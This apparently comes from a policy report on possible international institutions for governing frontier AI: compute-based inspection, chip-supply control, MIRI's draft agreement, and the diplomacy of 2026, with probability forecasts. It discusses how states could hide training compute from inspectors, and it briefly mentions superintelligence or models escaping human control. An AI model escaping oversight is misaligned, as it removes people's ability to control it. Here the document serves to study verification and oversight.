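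More governments take the dangers seriously now than when the critics wrote, as the number of speeches about AI at the UN in September 2026 suggests. But an agreement would also have more to cover. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues could still assume that running existing models would not bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. Inspectors would therefore also have to check what models do after training, which is much harder.

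### An inspectorate

An AI inspectorate would work like the IAEA or the OPCW. Governments would declare their large data centres, chips and training runs, and inspectors would check the declarations. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would also share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy. It would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes and would start with common tests of models before inspecting data centres. Gomes also wants a body with functions like the IAEA's. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, argue from the record on nuclear weapons and infectious diseases that governments can control AI too.

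Inspectors could measure four things. They could count chips, which have serial numbers, and measure electricity use, which is about 1 kilowatt per top-end chip once cooling and other equipment are included. They could compare a country's list of data centres with satellite pictures. They could also estimate the size of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

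A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers use as a standard for comparison, can do about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second. Sixteen H100s running at half capacity would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The limit in the MIRI draft is 10^24 FLOP, slightly below what some leading models of 2025 needed.

But a small, well-hidden group of chips can reach that limit too. The next table combines training times from Scher and colleagues with detection findings from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

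| H100 chips, or equivalent | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Can outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | Yes, unless its owner goes to great lengths to hide it |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | Usually, from its cooling towers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Hard, because the cooling looks like a hotel's or a hospital's |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | Not from outside, because it fits in a 12-metre container |

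The evidence for the 10 MW line is thin because it comes from one computer program that searched satellite images. The program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but a government that wanted to hide a site would also try harder than the owners of those data centres did.

Raising the limit would make inspection much easier, but a limit high enough to verify may be too high to prevent the danger. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a maximum for training, and two of those set it at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10^27. Governments made a similar choice in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests in the air but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect.

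### What the verification research has not solved

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three jobs: monitoring declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Most of the research has gone into monitoring declared chips, but inspectors are likely to fail first at finding hidden ones.

For declared sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out layers of checks that do not all depend on the same equipment. Some use security features in the chips, others use devices outside them, such as taps on the network cables, and others rely on people, including whistleblowers. In one method, the operator records everything the chips do, and inspectors rerun a random sample of the work on machines they trust. If one piece in twenty of the record is false and inspectors rerun 60 pieces, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false piece (1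 − 0.95^60). Inspectors also want cable taps and power meters to check that the operator left nothing out of the record.

Inspectors could start visiting data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, though it takes too much labour to be continuous. The strictest level of auditing, which is meant to defeat active deception, is not yet feasible. In 2025, Scher and colleagues still agreed with a 2024 estimate that security features able to withstand secret tampering by a government might take two to five years to develop. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising on a smaller problem, by inspecting exported chips in person or by video to confirm they are where the buyer said they would be.

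Finding hidden chips depends on knowing how many exist. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave about a million unexplained, enough for a hundred secret sites of 10,000 chips each. Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium, because an inspector can count them without measurement error. The problem is establishing how many there are when inspections begin, as it was with plutonium in North Korea, where inspectors doubted the first declaration.

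Dispersed computing weakens several of these checks. Training normally requires chips to exchange large amounts of data, so one idea is to limit the connections between groups of chips, which would hinder training but still let them run finished models. But newer methods train with much less communication, so the work can be spread across sites that each look like an ordinary data centre. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many small sites may also match one large site at running models, without any of them being big enough to detect.

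The computing needed to train a model to a given ability is also falling, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the MIRI draft lets anyone train at that size without permission. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods, a restriction that is even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists 28 ways to verify it, from paid whistleblowers to sting operations. But it also cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models on fewer than 8 H100s. Some of the most important ideas work differently at large scale, so cheaters would still have to run bigger tests that inspectors might notice.

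Confidentiality may be the hardest political problem. The MIRI draft would give international staff supervised access to a company's training code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. A data centre may also hold military work. Coe and Vaynman describe this dilemma, in which inspections strict enough to catch cheating reveal too much. Scher suggests that an AI system could read the code and report only violations. Both governments would then have to trust that system and be sure it saw all the code.

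The largest data centres are as conspicuous as any uranium plant, so an AI inspectorate would have something to examine. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the capacity of the largest one then operating at 946 megawatts. Critics often object that software leaves nothing to inspect, and they are right about finished models and small sites. An inspectorate could probably enforce a limit on the very largest training runs with methods that exist or are close to ready, but it could not yet enforce a limit as low as MIRI's.

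### Control of the chip supply

Several proposals give chips the role that uranium had in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let a country import advanced chips only if the International AI Agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz describes, combines limits on supply with a promise to share the benefits of AI, as Eisenhower did with atomic energy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Pause Button" that combines a worldwide chip register, production limits and chips that stop working unless their owner renews a licence.

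Controlling the supply of AI chips has an advantage over accounting for nuclear material, because chips usually go out of service within a few years, while plutonium stays dangerous for thousands. If every new chip were registered, the untracked stock would shrink and age. Tracking also works no matter how low the limit on training is, because it follows each chip from the factory.

One objection is that supply control run by the United States and its allies would protect their lead, and other governments would see this as clearly as Moscow did in 1946. Supporters reply that the NPT was unequal too, and that most countries accepted it in return for technology. That reply may hold for countries that cannot make their own chips, but it fails for China, which has a chip industry. In December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek said that Huawei's chips already handled substantial live traffic for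 one of its models, according to TechNode.

Restrictions also lead to smuggling. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Gomes concludes that governments should restrict less and build checks into the chips, which would work only once those checks are hard to break.

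### The 2025 draft agreement

The MIRI draft combines an inspectorate with control of supply and is the most detailed plan of its kind. It would stop the development of superintelligence until people learn how to build it safely, which may take decades. An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement, and a technical body would do the daily work. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

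The rules for training depend on size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model. For further training of models that already exist, the limit is 10^23.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10^22, developers need no permission.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, governments would have to move every group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities, where inspectors would monitor their use. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Companies would still own their chips. The technical body would track new chips from the factory, and countries outside the agreement would normally get none.

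Any party could ask for a challenge inspection, and the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues say they took this from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, but under the draft the whole council must agree to start one, so the United States or China could block any inspection of its own territory. Each would have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which both would keep using under the draft's terms.

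Enforcement begins with sanctions and can end in sabotage or air strikes on data centres. Other parties would promise not to treat these attacks as aggression. The draft relies on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but many lawyers deny that this right covers an attack on a danger that may be years away. Scher and colleagues also count it as an advantage that chips are easier to destroy when they are gathered in known places. After the bombing of Iran's declared nuclear plants, some governments would see that vulnerability as a reason not to declare their chips.

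A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. This is much stricter than the NPT's three months' notice.

The draft sets out six stages, starting with steps that need little trust:

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems every year and give notice of large training runs.
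3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to solve the safety problems.
6. They build superintelligence under joint supervision.

Scher and colleagues answer the objection that all this surveillance would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence would have more power than any government has today. Their argument depends on the claim that superintelligence is near and that a halt is the only way to avoid it. They accept that in 2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign. Their plan would also require the United States to give up its lead in AI, as it refused to do with the atomic bomb in 1946.

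### Certifying countries

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation, modelled partly on ICAO's audits, that would certify countries instead of companies. To be certified, a country would have to show that it regulates civilian AI to an agreed standard. Members would refuse goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries and limit those countries' access to chips. The plan leaves out military AI, so the leading states would have to concede less than they would to an inspectorate with access to everything.

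ICAO's audits work because airlines have to land in other countries. A government that develops AI for its own army or its own large market needs other countries' approval less, and the United States and China could both retaliate against trade limits. But the companies that build frontier models want customers abroad, and their home governments want that too. Certification would therefore probably work better on other countries than on the United States and China. It also takes time. Governments founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set rules against money laundering, and it first published a list of uncooperative countries in 2000.

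### A joint laboratory

The phrase "CERN for AI" is used for two very different ideas. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was founded in 1954 by twelve countries to share machines that none of them could easily afford alone. It publishes its results, and no member had to stop doing physics at home. An AI laboratory on this model could do safety research that companies neglect. It would have no control over AI development elsewhere, but for that reason governments could agree to it fairly easily.

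The more ambitious idea is an international project that would replace national and private ones, as the Atomic Development Authority would have done. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived that plan for AI, while admitting that it has no modern precedent. Belfield proposes a middle course: the United States and its allies would pool their frontier training with the companies, starting with a pilot project, then absorb the remaining projects, and seek agreements with adversaries last. Belfield expects that by 2030 a frontier data centre could use 5 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so few countries could pay for one alone.

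The main weakness of Belfield's proposal is its order of events. China would see an allied project much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan, as a way for rivals to finish ahead and then negotiate. Belfield answers that a joint project would be more legitimate and secure than the likely alternatives, projects run by a few companies or by single governments. That is a fair argument among allies, but it gives China no reason to wait. A joint project may also not last, since Intelsat's jointly owned network survived only until its strongest member came to prefer competition.

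### Panels, warnings and framework conventions

The remaining models would require much less. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which dates from 1988, reviews research for governments but does none itself. Its first report came out in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later. Rough equivalents already exist for AI in the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. The IPCC takes five to seven years over each full report, which is too slow to be useful for AI, so these panels have to publish much more often. They also depend on companies to reveal what their unreleased models can do. A panel could still reduce the disagreement about danger that critics of the nuclear comparison point to, although emissions have kept rising through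 three decades of climate reports.

Rivals have often agreed to warn each other even when they would not limit their weapons. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Governments adopted a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. An AI version would require governments to report a model that escaped control or an attack that spread by mistake. Such a channel fails if one side doesn't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. But governments can keep giving notice even when relations are very bad. When Russia suspended New START that same month, it said it would keep announcing its missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

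A framework convention would set up institutions first and leave the limits to later protocols. Supporters can point to the ozone layer, where governments signed a framework in 1985 and agreed only two years later to cut the chemicals that damage it. Climate is less encouraging, since the United States never ratified the 1997 protocol that would have limited its emissions. AI looks more like climate, because the industry is enormous and nothing can replace it. Scher contrasts the ozone chemicals, a market of about $10 billion, with Nvidia, whose shares were worth $4 trillion in 2025. Comparing sales with a company's value exaggerates the gap, but it is still large. The Council of Europe has had a framework convention on AI and human rights since 2024, but it lets governments leave out national security, where the worst dangers are.

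### The models compared

The last table shows which of the five conditions behind past partial successes each model meets today. The times are rough estimates based on the nearest precedents and are counted from the start of serious negotiations. Those negotiations have not started for the stricter models.

| Model | Level on the control scale | Conditions met today | Likely time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
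| Scientific panel | 1 | Leading states give up little; companies can live with it | Exists in a weak form |
| Incident notices and hotlines | 1, or 2 with a treaty | Leading states give up little; companies can live with it | Months to 2 years |
| Laboratory for safety research | 1 | Leading states give up little; companies can live with it | 3 to 5 years |
| Framework convention | 2 | Leading states give up little at first | 2 to 4 years, and much longer for binding limits |
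| Chip control by the United States and its allies | 1, as a suppliers' club | Chips are easy to identify; staying out is costly, except for China | 2 to 4 years |
| Certification of countries | Close to 3 | Staying out is costly for most countries | About 10 years |
| Inspectorate for the largest training runs | 3 | Inspectors have something specific to look for | 4 to 13 years |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 4, since it licenses training | Large sites are easy to find; staying out would be costly | More than 10 years, unless both leaders become much more alarmed |
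| International project with a monopoly | 4 | Large sites are easy to find | No precedent |

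## Judging today's predictions of an international AI agency

So far governments have adopted only the weakest of the models that earlier technologies suggest for AI. They have a scientific panel, a forum for discussion, a promised hotline and several declarations. Since 2023 prominent people have asked for much more, and some of the deadlines they proposed have passed.

### What people asked for, 2023 to 2025

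In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in a post on governing superintelligence that the world was "likely to eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". They wanted an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict the release of any model above a certain capability or amount of compute. Such an authority would be level 3 on the control scale, with some features of level 4. Their statement can't be scored as a forecast because they predicted only a need for such an agency and gave no date.

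The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said on 12 June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, and added that only member states could create one. In November, at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain, he called more generally for global oversight based on the principles of the UN Charter, according to Global Issues' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023).

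Guterres did set a deadline for one kind of AI, autonomous weapons. In October 2023 he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude a binding treaty on them by 2026. On 24 November 2026, weeks before the deadline, he was still asking governments to begin negotiations, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

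In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, offered the UK as a home for global AI safety regulation. Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money, later gave an 8 per cent chance that London would have an AI watchdog modelled on the IAEA by 1 January 2026, and nobody set one up.

In September 2024 an advisory body that Guterres had appointed published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It decided against recommending an international agency for the time being. It proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small UN office, among other things, and said that governments might need an institution with verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue eleven months later.

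China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025. Chinese officials described it as a "useful supplement" to the UN (Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025)). WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, and any willing government could join (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, but the members were still settling WAICO's leadership and governance (SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global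 AI Cooperation* (2026)).

WAICO went from proposal to signed treaty in less than a year. That is very fast, and the main reason is that the treaty requires so little. The objectives listed in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) include wider cooperation, better access to AI and the promotion of safe and ethical systems, but no limits on models and no inspectors. WAICO is therefore at level 1, although a treaty created it.

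The proposals of 2023 to 2025 fared much like those of earlier decades. Governments acted quickly on the requests that required little of the leading states, but they have not begun to negotiate an inspectorate.

### The proposals and agreements of 2026

The next table rates the main events of 2026 on the control scale by what their texts commit anyone to do. A proposal that no other government has accepted counts as level 0, as Eisenhower's 1953 speech did.

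| Event | What it does | Level | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel (members appointed in February) and Global Dialogue (6–7 July) | Experts assess the evidence and governments discuss it | 1 | The United States voted against the panel's membership |
| WAICO agreement, 16 July | Founds a body for cooperation | 1 | The United States |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, 21 September | Asks UN members to "explore" an institution | 1 | The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India |
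| US-China dialogue and incident channel, 25 September | Sets up talks and a way to send alerts | 1 | Every other country |
| Singapore's idea, 26 September | Suggests a framework convention | 0 | No other government has signed anything |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Promises common evaluation methods and incident reports | 1 | The United States, China, Germany, Google, Meta, all Chinese companies |
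| US-China understanding on military AI, 19 November | Keeps people involved in military decisions | 1 | Every other country |
| Guterres's request, 23 November | Asks for a framework within a year | 0 | No government has yet committed to the deadline |
| British proposal, 30 November | Suggests four principles for the G20 | 0 | The G20 has not yet agreed to anything |

News reports sometimes make these texts sound stricter than they are. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) described the Finnish-Norwegian call as a demand for binding international oversight of frontier models, but the word "binding" does not appear in the full text published by the office of the President of Finland. The call's firmest demand is for companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and it does not specify who would require the testing.

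**Washington and Beijing.** The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would qualify. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

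Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the gathering of Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

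Bessent announced the understanding on military AI after he came home. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first says that people must take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that they must take part in launching a "major military operation". The first version would cover an AI system that picks targets for a single drone, but the second probably would not. Udinmwen wrote on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the promise would work. It is some progress from the narrower statement President Biden and Xi made in 2024 about human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but there is still no way to check compliance.

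Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The declaration goes further than most earlier ones by committing developers to build ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". But the safety standards it refers to are those of national authorities, and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incident reports would help.

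The UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of the scientific panel in February by 117 votes to 2. In June the panel warned that AI could do catastrophic damage, either on its own or in the hands of malicious people (UNRIC, *From AI to 'killer robots'*, 2026). Guterres then opened the first Global Dialogue in Geneva by saying that companies and governments were deploying AI faster than anyone could keep up with (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

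On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He is asking for less than the agency he backed in 2023, but he has now set a deadline. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

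Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN to explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" and suggested that a new institution could do for AI some of what the IAEA and the ITU do in their fields. Such a convention would reach level 2 at most until governments added protocols with inspectors. He also said it was too late to call for a halt because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake for companies.

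The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20, the group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs it in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four principles of human control, openness about risks, independent checks and use for good, none of which mentions a new international body. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the independent experts could be "embedded within the AI labs", according to a transcript published by Liam Byrne, a committee member (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). This would look much like an inspectorate if foreign governments could send the experts, but he did not propose that. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but its members decide by consensus and make no binding rules, so the compact would be at level 1.

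Two groups of countries are now forming. China leads one through WAICO, and a set of mostly European and other middle-sized democracies leads the other through the Finnish-Norwegian call and the Paris Declaration. A few governments belong to both, such as Kazakhstan, which signed the call and the WAICO agreement. The United States has joined neither and deals with China directly.

### What the forecasting sites say

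The latest available forecasts all date from before the diplomacy of September to November 2026, and some are much older.

| Question | Site and date | Probability | What could count as yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency "like IAEA" to oversee transformative AI before 2030 | Metaculus, December 2024, 69 forecasters | 50% | An agency without the United States or China, perhaps without inspectors |
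| The same question, copied to another site | Manifold, December 2025 | 66% | The same |
| A new AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members before 2029 | Metaculus, July 2026, 86 forecasters | 35% | A body that only meets and publishes reports |
| The United States and China both party to an AI regulation treaty by 2030 | Metaculus, July 2025 | 19% | A treaty without inspectors |
| An IAEA-style watchdog in force by 30 May 2027 | Manifold, December 2025, 20 traders | 64% | A watchdog that only small countries have joined |
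| A global AI organisation for safety and regulation by the end of 2028 | Manifold, December 2025 | 40% | Possibly WAICO |
| An enforced international moratorium on frontier AI by the end of 2033 | Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, March 2026, 9 traders | 23% | Only a halt above a set threshold, with serious enforcement |

These forecasts deserve little weight individually. Two of the Manifold prices contradict each other. The price was 64 per cent for an IAEA-style watchdog in force by May 2027, but only 40 per cent for a global AI organisation by the end of 2028, although the first would almost certainly count as the second. Only 20 people had traded on the watchdog question. Its price was far too high, because less than six months remain and governments are not negotiating anything that fits the question's description.

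The middle half of the Metaculus forecasts for the agency "like IAEA" ran from 20 to 65 per cent. Some of that spread probably came from forecasters' different ideas of how closely an agency must resemble the IAEA.

The G7 question has the clearest trend. It stood at 46 per cent in Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025), and had fallen to 35 per cent by July 2026. Forecasters listed American opposition as a main reason. Events since then may have raised the chance again. Four G7 governments signed the Paris Declaration, and Germany signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, so five of the seven now support some form of closer cooperation. If the Paris signatories turned their plans into a permanent organisation, the answer would be yes even if the United States and China did not join and the organisation had no inspectors.

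### A worked forecast

The forecast covers three outcomes, each by the end of 2030 and by the end of 2045: a new intergovernmental body of any kind for AI, an inspectorate, and a licensing authority that binds both the United States and China. The estimates date from 5 December 2026.

A new international AI body of any kind is about 95 per cent likely by 2030 and 98 per cent likely by 2045. Past base rates matter little here, because 37 governments have already joined the WAICO agreement. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also proposed, came into force six months after the first signatures in June 2015, and WAICO will probably come into force too.

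A more useful question is whether the United States and China will both join a new body. Of the seven earlier technologies old enough to count, only civil aviation had a new permanent body with both leading states as members (the United States and Britain, in ICAO) within seven and a half years of the first serious demand for control. Atomic energy and chemical weapons had one within 22 years. For AI, counting from OpenAI's post of May 2023, those periods run to about the end of 2030 and the end of 2045. Laplace's rule gives (1 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2), or 22 per cent, by 2030, and (3 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2), or 44 per cent, by 2045.

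The 22 per cent estimate for 2030 needs a large cut, because President Trump rejects global regulation and his term runs until January 2029. Such adjustments are easiest to make in odds, the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. A probability of 22 per cent is odds of 22 to 78, or 0.28. Dividing by four gives odds of 0.07, which is a probability of about 7 per cent. Americans will have held five more presidential elections by 2045, so Trump's opposition is weak evidence about that date and the estimate can stay at 44 per cent.

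Under an **inspectorate**, international inspectors or licensing officials would check compliance with binding rules on frontier AI in whichever countries join. The starting point is again the seven earlier cases, of which none had an inspectorate after seven and a half years and two had one after 22.

| Step | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | (0 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2) = 11% | (2 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2) = 33% |
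| Starting odds | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Both leading states still want what the rules would limit | × 1/4 | × 1/2 |
| No negotiations on a treaty text | × 1/2 | × 1 |
| Wide attention, some support from companies, large sites that inspectors can find | × 2 | × 2 |
| Training becomes cheaper and easier to hide | × 1 | × 2/3 |
| Final odds | 0.031 | 0.33 |
| Probability | 3% | 25% |

The multipliers are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. The two conditions that mattered most in the past were that the leading states gave up little they wanted and that the strongest rivals both wanted the agreement. The first multiplier is large because both conditions are missing. It is no larger because an inspectorate can exist without a leading state, as the seabed authority does without the United States. The penalty for 2045 is smaller because governments can change their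 minds in nineteen years.

The second multiplier reflects the late start on AI. Three and a half years after the first serious demands to control atomic energy, chemical weapons and biological weapons, governments had already spent years negotiating. At the same point with AI, they have only talked about whether to negotiate.

The third multiplier is above one because the conditions that helped past agreements are partly present. Inspectors could find the largest data centres, most countries need foreign chips, and several of the main developers signed in Paris. But a training run that needs a conspicuous site today may not need one in the 2030s, so the last multiplier lowers the later figure.

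No technology has ever had **a licensing authority that binds the United States and China**, so the estimate for AI starts from the chance of an inspectorate. Of the three inspecting or licensing bodies in the record, only the chemical one binds both leading states, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of (1 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 40 per cent, that an AI inspectorate would do so. The chemical body issues no licences, so the same rule gives a chance of (0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or 33 per cent, that an inspectorate binding both states would also issue them. Together these give about 13 per cent, and multiplying that by the chance of an AI inspectorate gives 0.4 per cent by 2030 and 3 per cent by 2045. The 33 per cent is mostly a guess, because it rests on a single case.

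### Reasons to go higher

The main reason is that the first condition could change suddenly if leaders came to fear, as Scher does, that a superintelligence would escape control. The British AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham in November that companies already use AI to build their next models, and that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. Xi regularly raises the theme of human control. The heads of leading American companies have started to ask for restraint, and company support helped to produce the chemical weapons inspectorate. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, and that Altman wrote that competitive pressure should not "justify recklessness".

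Past delays may also be a poor guide for a technology that develops as fast as AI. Governments quickly agreed on both the IAEA and WAICO once a leading state wanted them.

If Washington and Beijing opened talks on a treaty text in 2027, none of the penalties in the table would apply, and only the favourable factor of two would remain. The chance of an inspectorate would rise to 20 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2045. If both countries were negotiating the treaty, the 40 per cent step for binding them would no longer apply either, so the chance of a licensing authority would be a third of these figures.

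### Reasons to go lower

The American government is moving in the other direction. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. American officials reasoned similarly about the bomb in 1946. Sarah Kreps, who studies technology policy at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries' faith in AI as a competitive tool "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

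The US-China channel is also weak evidence that stronger agreements will follow. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not limit their missiles until 1972. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

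The speed of AI may not help either, because governments may need years to agree on a limit that could be obsolete when it takes effect. The competing groups of countries could also make a single agency less likely, since each group can now offer its members a body of their own. Guterres warned in February that without a common baseline "fragmentation wins" (Global Issues' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026)).

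A pessimist could start from the lowest yearly rate in the historical record, which counts failed efforts up to the present. That rate gives a 4 per cent chance over four years and 18 per cent over nineteen. If the pessimist then keeps the penalties and drops the favourable factor of two, the chance of an inspectorate falls to 0.5 per cent by 2030 and 7 per cent by 2045.

| Outcome | Low case | Central estimate | High case |
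|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate by the end of 2030 | 0.5% | 3% | 20% |
| Inspectorate by the end of 2045 | 7% | 25% | 50% |
| Licensing authority binding the United States and China by the end of 2030 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 7% |
| Licensing authority binding the United States and China by the end of 2045 | 1% | 3% | 17% |

Even the high case for 2030 is far below the 50 per cent that Metaculus gave an agency "like IAEA". Anyone who still accepts that figure must either expect the two leading states to change course almost immediately or count a much weaker body as an agency.
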